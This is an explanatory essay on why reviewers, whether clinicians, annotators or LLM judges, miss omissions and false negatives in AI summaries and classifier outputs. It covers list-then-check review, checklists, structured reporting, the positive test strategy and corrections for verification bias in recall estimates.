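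A stricter setting still leaves far fewer false matches overall. Out of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 score in the loosest range and nine in the strictest. At the volunteers' error rates, about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine would get past both the system and the reviewer. These figures are rough because Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each range.

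The volunteers never saw the system's decision, so a "match" label cannot have swayed them. Border officers who do see one might accept more look-alikes. The experiment shows that a false positive can be hard to judge once a person looks at it, but it included no pairs that a system had wrongly rejected, so it cannot show whether misses would have been harder.

### Invented and omitted statements in text

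In text, the two errors are more alike than the argument from absence implies, because an invented statement in a summary is also missing from the source. A reviewer may have to search the whole record to confirm that a doctor never prescribed a drug named in the summary. If the record names a drug, the reviewer can confirm that the summary omits it by searching only the summary, which is shorter.

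The hospital records in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 115 sentences, and their AI summaries about 17. At those lengths, comparing every summary sentence with every source sentence takes 1,955 comparisons, whether the reviewer starts from the summary or the source. Looking for inventions is still easier than looking for omissions, because the reviewer starts from 17 sentences instead of 115. Reviewers who remember the record can skip most of the comparisons in either direction, but they still have to decide which of its 115 sentences are worth looking for in the summary.

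Omissions were also the more common error in those summaries. The study used a language model to label the sentences, and it marked about 6% of the summary sentences as unsupported and 49% of the source sentences as important but missing from the summary. A reader would find an unsupported sentence in about one of every 16 summary sentences and an omission in about one of every two source sentences, so omissions would take less searching to find, unlike in the messaging example.

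Bedi and colleagues gave three clinicians summaries of hospital records and doctor-patient conversations, with the source beside each summary, and asked them to highlight important content that the summary lacked. The study collected 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians highlighted only 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. Time may have been the main obstacle in the hospital records, which contained about 56 omitted sentences each.

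In 37 of the reviews, software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out. The clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves in these reviews, but the increase over reviews without marks was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The software marked 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a further 22.3% that it had not marked. They therefore found about half of the unmarked omissions, much the same share as when they worked without any marks. Bedi and colleagues report no comparable catch rate for invented statements, so their study cannot show whether clinicians catch those more often than omissions.

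Biro and colleagues (2025) did compare omissions with factual errors, by planting both in AI-drafted messages to patients and having physicians review the drafts. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. They also note that the physicians worked without the source document. If so, a wrong statement lost much of its advantage over an omission, because the physicians could see it but had nothing to compare it with. Catching either kind of error then depended on what they already knew or suspected.

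In radiology reports, by contrast, a reader can check for omissions within the document. For *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors. A radiology report lists findings and then summarizes them in an "impression". Some omissions left a finding out of the impression, as when a report described thickened sinus linings and then called the scan normal. Others dropped a word, so that "no fracture" became "fracture". A careful reader can detect either kind by comparing the two parts, and the dropped "no" also leaves a false statement in the text.

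In that study, one resident caught 25% of the critical omissions and another caught 50%. Each caught only 33% of a mixed group of errors that were visible on the page, including wrong dates and units, such as a measurement in millimetres that should have been in centimetres. Fox and colleagues found that all 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of omissions, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%. That range excludes the resident who caught 25%, so the figures in the two papers are probably based on different sets of omissions.

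### Clinicians with pre-filled annotations

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how people treat unmarked text. In the study, 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still at medical school, annotated doctors' notes. They marked each phrase that named a medical concept, such as a symptom, drug or procedure, and chose a label for it from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries.

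In the first stage, nobody received pre-filled annotations. In the second, most participants opened notes in which the software had marked and labelled about three quarters of the phrases that should be marked. They could accept, change or delete each suggestion and had to add the remaining phrases themselves. About 15% of the labels were wrong. Five participants also saw suggestions on phrases that should not have been marked. Levy and colleagues took these from real mistakes made by existing software.

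| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked phrases that the software suggested correctly | 89% | over 99% |
| Marked phrases that the software did not suggest | 74% | 58% |
| Marked compound terms that the software did not suggest | 64% | 31% |
| Left a wrong label unchanged | – | 17% |
| Kept a mark on a wrong phrase | – | 33% |

In classifier terms, participants caught 67% of the false positives and 58% of the false negatives. The difference is in the same direction as in the Sandia results, but it is only nine points, and one figure is an average for five people while the other is a median for a larger group. Wrong labels on correctly marked phrases were easier to catch, and participants caught 83% of them.

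Participants who started from unmarked text, shown in the column without suggestions, still left out 26% of the harder phrases, so more than half of the 42% missed by the group with suggestions may have had nothing to do with the software. The other 16 points are better evidence of an effect, because Levy and colleagues could compare the same people across two stages. From the first stage to the second, the share of harder phrases that people marked fell by 12% on average among those who received suggestions and rose by 4% among those who did not. The groups were small, with only three people working without suggestions in the second stage, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

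These people could evidently find many of the phrases, since they had marked similar ones before. They spent about as long on each unsuggested phrase they marked as they had in the first stage, but they marked fewer of them. In video recordings, some of the fastest participants dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest of the note. The size of a person's drop was unrelated to how well they had done in the first stage.

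The wrong suggestions may have done more harm per phrase than the missing ones. Participants kept a third of them, including marks on the word "sister" and on a phrase that ran across two sentences. Nobody in the other groups marked any of the wrong phrases that Levy and colleagues give as examples. If the same is true of the other wrong phrases, a wrong suggestion raised the chance of an error from almost nothing to 33%, while a missing suggestion raised it from 26% to 42%. Reviewers working without suggestions would rarely mark a false positive but often miss a true item, so the two catch rates alone may not show which kind of machine error did more harm to the reviewer's work.

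Participants did not notice the change in their own work. All of them said afterwards that the suggestions had made the harder phrases easier to mark. One person's share of those phrases fell from 63% to 37%, yet that person reported having double-checked for parts without annotations. The participants had become less likely to notice a missing phrase but still trusted their searches, so a reviewer's belief that they would have noticed a missing item is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

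### What could reconcile the results

The studies agree that people overlook many omissions, but they disagree about whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. This may be partly because researchers differ in what they count as an omission. People usually agree that a wrong statement is wrong, but every summary has to leave something out, and competent people differ about what that should be. Two clinicians labelled omissions for Bedi and colleagues, and their agreement, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for doctor-patient conversations.

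*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted the invented item, and the least experienced one left it in. When the same physicians wrote notes without the AI for the cases with omissions, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item that the AI draft had omitted. Physicians who noticed every omission but restored only what they would have written themselves would therefore restore about 42% of the omitted items. Some of the omissions counted as overlooked in other studies may also be ones that clinicians noticed but did not mind.

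Readers also need to know where a missing fact should have been. A radiologist expects the impression to account for every serious finding, and an empty box labelled "Allergies" is as visible as a wrong entry. Free text seldom shows readers where a fact belongs. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A reviewer who finds nothing under the expected heading may therefore have to read the whole note before calling the fact missing.

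An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same facts for both kinds of error. Clinicians would agree on which facts a note must contain. The researchers would then remove each fact from some copies of the note and falsify it in others, so that the two kinds of error matched in importance and difficulty. Half of the reviewers would have the source beside the note and half would not, and the researchers would record both the errors caught and any objections to correct content. They would need about 175 judgements on each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap around a catch rate of 50%, and more if the same few reviewers made all the judgements.

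If a missing item gives reviewers nothing to check, reviewers who have the source document should catch clearly more falsified facts than removed ones. The gap should shrink when they don't have the source, or when the note has a labelled place for every required fact. Biro and colleagues found that reviewers without the source caught both kinds of error at equal rates. That result would be harder to attribute to the missing source if reviewers who had it also caught both equally often in free text.

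## Listing what should be present and checking each entry

One way to help reviewers notice missing items is to have them first list what a summary should contain and then look for each entry. The list gives them something to check even when the summary omits an item. They answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the summary mention the penicillin allergy?", instead of the open question "Is anything missing?"

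List-then-check review has four steps:

1. Read the source without the output, and list the facts that the output should contain. Someone who reads the output first may list only what is already there.
2. Delete trivial and duplicate entries, and grade the rest by how much harm their absence would do.
3. Look for each entry in the output and record whether it is present.
4. Apply a rule to the results, such as returning any output that lacks a critical fact.

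Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a cough, and software drafts this note: "Dry cough for three weeks. Lungs clear. Probably viral. Return at once if coughing blood." A reviewer working from the recording of the visit might produce this list.

| Fact from the conversation | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks | Critical | Yes |
| Allergic to penicillin | Critical | No |
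| Lungs clear on examination | Supporting | Yes |
| Return at once if coughing blood | Critical | Yes |
| Works as a teacher | Minor | No |

Every statement in the note is true, so a reviewer who checked only those statements would approve it. Checking the note against the list shows that it omits the patient's allergy and job. The reviewer sends the note back because of the missing allergy, but the doctor can reasonably leave out the job.

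This method requires someone who can list in advance what should be present. For a medical note, the list can come from the conversation the note is based on, and for an aerial photograph, it may come from a register of known buildings. The messaging service has no list of its harmful messages, since producing one is the classifier's job. Its reviewers could at most list kinds of harm, such as threats and scams, and search for each kind.

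### Language models reviewing answer keys and edited texts

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that use language models as reviewers. Chen and colleagues gave models answer keys that listed the English words with a given meaning, and asked them to remove wrong words and add missing ones. Some keys contained two planted wrong words, and others were missing two correct ones. Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters removed 71% and 86% of the planted words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5% but added an average of more than five unsupported words to keys that were already complete. Some of those words may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary omits, so this figure probably overstates the model's mistakes.

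Chen and colleagues repeated the test with mechanical rules, such as "contains a double letter", to remove doubt about what belonged in a key. They showed all 15 candidate words to the reviewer, this time a stronger model, GPT-5.1. It caught far more of the missing words but also made many needless changes to intact keys.

| | Planted errors caught | Intact keys changed in the same way | Difference |
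|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 94% | 64% | 30 points |
| Missing entries | 64% | 54% | 9 points |

After this correction, the gap between the two kinds of error is 21 points, compared with 61 and 71 points for the two smaller Qwen models before any correction. The 9 points for missing entries could be due to chance. The subtraction is also crude, because the model must name the planted error to get credit for a catch, while any removal or addition on an intact key counts as a false alarm. GPT-5.1 did even worse with omissions on the word-meaning keys, where it restored 57% of the missing words but added words to 84% of the keys that needed none.

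Chen and colleagues also found evidence for asking narrow questions. Qwen models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list every word that fitted a rule, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged one word at a time. However, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason before answering.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name missing lines when given both the original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged an F1 of 71%. When the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems and scored at least 86% on code. An ordinary file-comparison program would solve either task perfectly.

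The researchers then put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, and the three models' scores rose by an average of 42% relative to their earlier scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 67% to 83%. A row of underscores helped less, and the average gain across both markers was 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a language model's attention mechanism needs text to attend to, and a gap provides none. But a marker also shows where lines are missing and how many, so scores should rise even if this explanation is wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

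Someone reviewing a real summary has to know where the gap is before inserting such a marker. A form designer can add an "Allergies" field without knowing whether that information will be missing, and the field marks the gap if it is left empty.

The difference between added and missing content does not appear in every experiment. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, some with a necessary step deleted and some with an invented supporting fact. The models passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Three of the four flagged invented facts as rarely as deleted steps, while the largest flagged 29% of invented facts and 5% of deleted steps. One of the smaller models approved almost everything, so it could hardly have shown a difference. Madiraju asked whether the answer followed, not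 whether any steps were missing, and a reader who can work out the deleted step might reasonably pass the solution.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues ran the most detailed test of list-then-check review, in which AI judges compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They work at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend.

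The researchers needed notes whose omissions they knew exactly. They could not use clinicians' notes from public datasets as the standard, because an audit by language models found serious discrepancies with the transcript in all 98, averaging seven to eleven per note. So they used one model to list the facts in each transcript and others to audit the list, then repaired the notes to match it. From each repaired note they made copies with a single error each. The main test set had 293 copies that lacked a fact, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 intact notes for comparison.

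Eight versions of a plain AI judge then scored the notes. Some had to check only that the transcript supported the note, while others also had to check that the note was complete. The versions also differed in whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and in whether they answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

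A clinic has no intact version of a note to compare with, so Fox and colleagues also measured how often each judge flagged notes shown one at a time. One version of the judge that checked only for support flagged 84% of the notes with added or altered facts, 9.6% of those with omissions and 8.9% of the intact ones. The table compares some of the plain judges with the two list-then-check methods. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates in each row.

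| | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Also checks completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 |
| The same, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Also checks completeness, score out of 10, eight answers combined | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step list-then-check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
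| Single-prompt list-then-check | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it more likely to flag notes in general. It flagged four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many intact ones. Voting did little because it averages out random variation between answers, and eight answers from a judge that has missed an omission contain no more information about it than one.

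One change of wording did improve the company's existing judge. Adding an instruction to report clinically important omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, while the share of intact notes it wrongly flagged stayed at 12%.

Fox and colleagues also used a program to rewrite the judge's prompt. The program produced an instruction to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. This prompt worked poorly at first because the judge could not reason before answering. The version that allows reasoning first is the single-prompt method in the table.

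### Two list-then-check methods and their weaknesses

The first stage of the multi-step method extracts about 39 facts per transcript without using the note. The second deletes weak entries and grades the others, and the third records whether each remaining fact is in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The final rule, about critical facts, matters because one omission from a list of about 38 facts barely changes the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller test set, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59% on the full set, but it also flagged 36% of the intact notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

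The single-prompt method makes and checks its list in one answer, then scores the note and flags it if the score is below 10 out of 10. Its d′ is almost the same as the multi-step method's, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. Neither d′ is precise, because the two methods produced only seven and three false alarms. The multi-step method names the missing fact, but the single-prompt method gives only a score, so someone must reread the note to find out what is wrong.

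Neither method gives much assurance that an unflagged note is complete. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes (20%) lack an important fact. At the measured rates, the multi-step method would flag about 71 notes, 49 of them correctly, and 16% of the unflagged notes would still lack an important fact. The single-prompt method would flag about 123 notes, 74 of them correctly, and 14% of the unflagged notes would still lack one.

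Judging each entry separately helped more than just having a list. On the smaller test set, a plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. If the same holds for people, a checklist that requires an answer to every entry should work better than a reference card beside the screen.

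The advantage also depends on the model. With a judge from Google's Gemini family, the multi-step method caught 22.1% of the omissions in the smaller set, and a plain judge caught 16.5%. Both raised false alarms on 2.1% of intact notes. An organisation with a strong model may therefore catch only a few percentage points more omissions by adding the extra steps.

Both methods almost always fail to flag a missing statement when the same fact appears elsewhere in the note. In 57 test notes, the main statement of a fact was missing but a full restatement remained, usually under a different heading. The multi-step method flagged none of these notes and the single-prompt method flagged four. This does little harm to someone who reads the whole note, but it could mislead a nurse who looks only under "Allergies". Fox and colleagues propose checking whether each fact appears in the section where it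 belongs, but they have not yet tested this.

The multi-step method is also worse at detecting invented content. Its paired discrimination on added or altered facts was 0.66, below all eight plain judges, because an invention does not remove anything from the list. Anyone using the method needs a separate check for false statements. The single-prompt method avoids this problem, scoring 0.98. It is also cheaper, costing about 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents for the multi-step method, or 14 cents when several notes share one list.

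On 261 notes written by three commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for the multi-step method and 44% for the single-prompt one. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because earlier checks could have missed omissions in the notes counted as complete. With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the single-prompt method caught 32% of the notes with a verified omission at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best plain judge caught 30% at a 10% false-alarm rate.

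The results are provisional, partly because Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some results. The physician who reviewed ten disagreements and sided with the multi-step method in all of them was one of the paper's authors, but did not know which judge had given which verdict. The test notes also came from lists of facts extracted from transcripts, which could favour a method that works the same way. A simpler recipe, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did about as well on paired discrimination, so this similarity probably does not explain the whole advantage.

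### Checklists and compulsory fields for people

It is unclear how far this applies to people, because the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions and factual errors about equally often. No known trial has compared how many omissions people catch when they review AI output with and without a list of expected items. The nearest evidence comes from medical diagnosis and radiology.

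Checklists for diagnosis have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes four studies. Two Canadian studies in cardiology found that checklists improved accuracy, a third favoured them in emergency care, and the fourth found no difference from usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* found no significant difference between trainee surgeons who used lists of possible diagnoses and those who did not (p = 0.56). Many of these checklists help a clinician reach or confirm a diagnosis, which is a different task from checking whether someone else's document is complete.

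Radiologists have more experience with compulsory fields through structured reporting, in which they fill in a form with a place for each expected finding instead of writing freely. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of brain tumour scans, found that 12 of 17 tumour-related items were each missing from 7% to 46% of the free-style reports. The structured reports covered the findings more thoroughly and took about eight minutes each. *A Critical Examination of Academic Hospital Practices* also cites research in which templates led radiologists to include findings relevant to multiple sclerosis more often.

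These studies mostly measure what a report mentions. A radiologist who writes nothing about the blood vessels may have examined them and found nothing wrong, so some of the gain is only better record-keeping. Requiring a field to be filled in also doesn't ensure that anyone looks carefully. In the brain tumour study, the expert using the form overlooked a tumour on a nerve, a bulging artery and a small stroke, although the form had fields for all three.

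The Sandia experiments are another reason for caution. Participants who saw no T in a picture had to click "Target Absent" before moving on, which amounts to a compulsory "none found". Even the most careful group overlooked at least a third of the unboxed Ts. A compulsory answer probably helps more when people have forgotten to consider something than when they have looked and failed to see it.

The starting value of each field matters too, because a prefilled "none found" puts a possibly false statement where a blank would have shown a gap. Some radiology templates begin with normal findings filled in, and the radiologist changes whatever is wrong. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, includes one study in which such templates alone did not affect error rates and another that concluded that carefully constructed ones can help. Francis, a radiologist, warns in *The Proceedings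 of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2019) that phrases such as "no gallstones" can remain in the report of a patient whose gallbladder has been removed. He also suggests that radiologists may spend less time looking at the images and so miss more findings. These points are his professional opinion rather than trial results.

A safer form would leave each field empty until the reviewer acts. It would also offer separate answers for "looked and found none", "did not look" and "does not apply", since a plain "none" could mean any of them. Answering every field takes time, including the many where nothing is wrong, so designers should require answers only where an omission would do serious harm.

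### Showing source text that the summary left out

Another design highlights passages in the source that the summary did not use, so reviewers can see facts it left out. Many interfaces start from the summary instead. In the prototype described in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (2023), clicking on a word in a summary brings up the source text that most influenced it. This helps readers find unsupported statements, but they can't click on a fact that is missing from the summary.

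Highlighting every unused passage would overwhelm most reviewers. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 hospital admissions with an average of 580 source sentences each. About 64% of those sentences had no connection to the clinician's summary of the stay. Even for a summary as good as the clinician's, this approach would highlight about 370 sentences per patient, nearly all of which the clinician had chosen to leave out.

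Their system therefore learns from past records which kinds of sentence clinicians tend to include in their summaries, and ranks the sentences of a new record by estimated importance. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the system displays the ones left out.

For 25 admissions, two clinicians each examined the system's ten highest-ranked suggestions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 suggestions per summary as meaningful omissions, and neither thought the other 4.4 worth adding. A system that used a language model to judge importance averaged 3.3 confirmed omissions. Lin and colleagues did not compare these results with what clinicians would find unaided, so the study shows that the suggestions are often useful but not that the display helps clinicians find more omissions.

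The software must also recognise when a summary covers a fact in different words. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test this in *COVERAGE-TRACE* by replacing a fact in the source, such as a quantity, with an alternative and measuring how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on the fact. They caution that the result still varies with wording, so the software could highlight a fact that the summary merely paraphrases.

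Bedi and colleagues ran the only known comparison of human reviewers with and without such highlights. They found an increase in the catch rate that could have been due to chance. A larger trial is needed to determine whether the benefit is real. It should also record how often clinicians add unimportant material because the software has highlighted it.

### Omissions that are not on the list

The main objection to all of these designs is that reviewers may stop looking after they check the last entry, and so miss anything the list leaves out. Chen and colleagues' argument makes this more serious, because noticing what is missing from the list is the same problem the list was meant to solve.

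How much a list of expected items helps depends on how complete it is and on whether reviewers keep searching for items that aren't on it. Suppose reviewers catch half of all omissions without a list, and 90% of the omissions that appear on one.

| Share of the omitted facts that are on the list | Catch rate if reviewers search for others as before | Catch rate if they stop at the end of the list |
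|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 72% |
| 50% | 70% | 45% |

A fairly complete list helps people whether or not they keep searching for other omissions. A list with only half of the omitted facts helps those who keep searching but leaves the others slightly worse off than if they had no list.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a list lacks the entry someone needs. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group received a list of 17 possible diagnoses and a warning that the right one might be missing, as it was in half of the cases. A second group had no list but wrote down the possibilities they considered, and a control group gave only a final diagnosis.

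| | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Wrote down their own possibilities | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List lacked the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Students with the incomplete list were accurate in 43% of cases, compared with 49% for students with no list, but this difference could easily be chance. The incomplete list also didn't stop students from thinking of other possibilities, since their notes included the right diagnosis in 66% of these cases, compared with 69% for students with no list. By these averages, a list would improve accuracy overall if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five.

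More worryingly, Kämmer and colleagues found that, after adjusting for case difficulty, students with a list were about 10 points more confident than the control group, whether or not the list contained the right diagnosis. A reviewer who finishes a checklist that leaves something out may likewise feel surer that nothing is missing, without having more reason to.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers search less for items that software has not pointed out. Levy and colleagues' annotators found fewer such items than they had without the software's help, but Bedi and colleagues' clinicians found about the same share. Both studies were small and neither used a checklist, so the outcome in the right-hand column of the first table remains a real possibility.

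How designers build a list also affects what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for invented consultations, excluding three lists that failed an audit. Real notes were harder. The multi-step method flagged 45 of the 87 commercial notes with a verified omission and named the verified fact in 34. The list may have left out the other facts, but the method could also have graded them as less than critical or wrongly recorded them as present.

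A list is most likely to fail when it omits the same facts as the output. If one model writes both the summary and the list, it may leave the same fact out of both, so a different model or a person should write the list. Lin and colleagues' system has a related weakness, because it learns what matters from past summaries and will tend to rank anything that clinicians habitually left out low.

Where a rule defines what belongs, a program can produce the list. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models that scored at most 0.48 when listing the words that fitted a rule scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program for a computer to run. Similarly, a hospital could take the drug list for a discharge summary from its prescribing records. The list would still omit any drugs that nobody had entered in those records, and a reviewer would have to learn about them from the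 patient.

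## The habit of checking only what was flagged

Reviewers can find false negatives only by looking at items the classifier did not flag, and many never do. People tend to check a rule by looking at the cases it picks out. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960, when Wason gave people a number puzzle.

Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he answered yes or no to each. A typical person guessed "numbers that increase by 2", tried sets such as 6, 8, 10, and became confident because every answer was yes. But Wason's rule was "increasing numbers". Every set that increases by 2 fits that rule, so only a set that broke the person's guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could show that the guess was too narrow.

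Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. People who follow it test a rule by examining cases where they expect to find a property, or cases they already know to have it. Klayman and Ha disagree with Wason's view that the habit is a search for confirmation, because a positive test can sometimes prove a guess wrong. Whether a test can do this depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as the table shows for the guess "increasing by 2".

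| True rule | Errors that sets fitting the guess can expose | Errors that other sets can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None | Misses, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | False positives, such as 1, 3, 5 | Misses, such as 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | False positives, such as 1, 3, 5 | None |

The classifier flagged 250 of the messaging service's 10,000 messages, and 200 of the 10,000 are harmful. It flagged 150 of the harmful messages, so the other 100 flags are false positives and the other 50 harmful messages are misses. A reviewer who checks only flagged messages can find all 100 false positives but no misses, however carefully they read, because every miss is among the 9,750 messages that were not flagged.

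### When checking flags is efficient

Klayman and Ha defend the habit on the grounds that people usually look for rare things. Suppose a classifier flags exactly as many items as there are true ones. Each false positive then leaves one true item unflagged, so there are as many misses as false positives. If 2% of items are true, the false positives are among the 2% that were flagged and the misses are among the other 98%. Checking a random flagged item is therefore 49 times as likely to find an error as checking a random unflagged one.

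The general relation uses the prevalence p, the share of items flagged f, and the share of unflagged items that are misses, m:

share of flags that are wrong = 1 − p/f + m(1 − f)/f

On the messaging service, 2% of items belong to the target class, the classifier flags 2.5% of items, and 0.51% of the unflagged items are misses, so 40% of the flags are wrong. When the share of items flagged equals the share that belong to the class, flags are the better place to look for errors as long as fewer than half of all items belong to it. Klayman and Ha think this covers most practical questions, since people tend to treat the rarer outcome as the one to explain. For example, if 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would probably study immunity.

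They also extend the argument to rules that can never be perfect. For these rules, the relevant measure is how far each error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate. Only 0.5% of the service's unflagged messages are misses, so that rate can exceed its minimum by at most half a percentage point. The service would still learn more about whether it had the best possible classifier by checking a flagged message than an unflagged one, unless the share of wrong flags was within half a percentage point of its own minimum.

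This is a good defence of positive tests for someone who wants to know whether a rule is right, because a single error of either kind can show that it is wrong. People who run a classifier already know it makes mistakes. They need to know how many of each kind it makes, and finding many false positives per hour does not tell them how many false negatives there are.

After checking all 250 flags, the reviewer knows that precision is 60% and that the classifier found 150 harmful messages. The other 9,750 messages might all be harmless or all be harmful, so recall could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%. If the classifier had missed 450 harmful messages instead of 50, recall would be 25% instead of 75%, but the reviewer would see the same flags and find the same errors.

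Whether the habit is reasonable can also depend on which error does more harm. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about turning away a good one can reasonably concentrate on the people hired. For a serious infectious disease, they recommend examining people who tested negative, because an untreated case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

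### Using positive tests to find misses

One version of Wason's puzzle helped people without changing their habit. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), who replaced "yes" and "no" with two invented names. Sets of increasing numbers were called DAX and all others MED. People tried even fewer sets they expected to contradict their current guess, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both, which greatly improved their success.

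A review interface could do something similar by labelling unflagged messages "harmless" instead of leaving them blank, and asking reviewers to test that label too. This is consistent with the Sandia study, where participants caught more misses when their instructions stressed the pictures without a target. However, Tweney and colleagues studied people discovering a rule, so their result may not apply to reviewing messages. Misses would also be just as rare under the new label, and reviewers would still have to read about 195 "harmless" messages to find one.

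Reviewers can also start with items known to belong to the class and check whether the classifier flagged them. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, and it does expose misses. A randomly chosen harmful message has a 25% chance of being a miss, compared with 0.5% for a randomly chosen unflagged message.

It is hard to collect known harmful messages without the classifier's help. If the service tested the classifier on messages that earlier flags had uncovered, it would find almost no misses. It could instead use messages that people reported before it installed the classifier. Recall measured on these might still be wrong, because people report threats more readily than scams that fool them.

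### How selective checking distorts recall

Many organisations check every flagged item and a few unflagged ones. Suppose the service checks all 250 flagged messages and a random 5% of the unflagged ones (about 488). It can expect to find 2.5 misses in the unflagged sample. If it pools the results without weighting them, it counts 152.5 harmful messages, 150 of which the classifier flagged, and calculates a recall of 98% when the true figure is 75%.

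The error comes from checking every flagged message but only one in 20 of the others. Each miss in the sample represents about 20 overall, so 2.5 misses imply 50. The classifier therefore caught 150 of the 200 messages it should have flagged, or 75%.

Medical researchers call this distortion "verification bias". It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive X-ray of their blood vessels. But giving every patient the same definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate.

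Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that, within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, the checked items are representative of the rest. Let a be the share of checked flags that are correct and b the share of checked unflagged items that are misses. With F flagged and U unflagged items in total,

corrected recall = aF / (aF + bU)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which some of the flagged cases are unchecked too. A scan finds something abnormal in 100 of 500 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. Biopsies of 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans find another five. Recall among the patients who had biopsies is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction formula applies each group's biopsy results to the whole group, which gives about 67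 cancers detected and 50 missed, or a recall of 57%.

Precision doesn't need this correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that precision stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked.

The correction removes the bias, but the result can depend on a few misses. In the messaging example, the 5% sample might contain none of the 50 misses or six of them.

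| Misses in the 5% sample | Chance | Uncorrected recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 99% | 88% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% | 79% |
| 3 | 22% | 98% | 71% |
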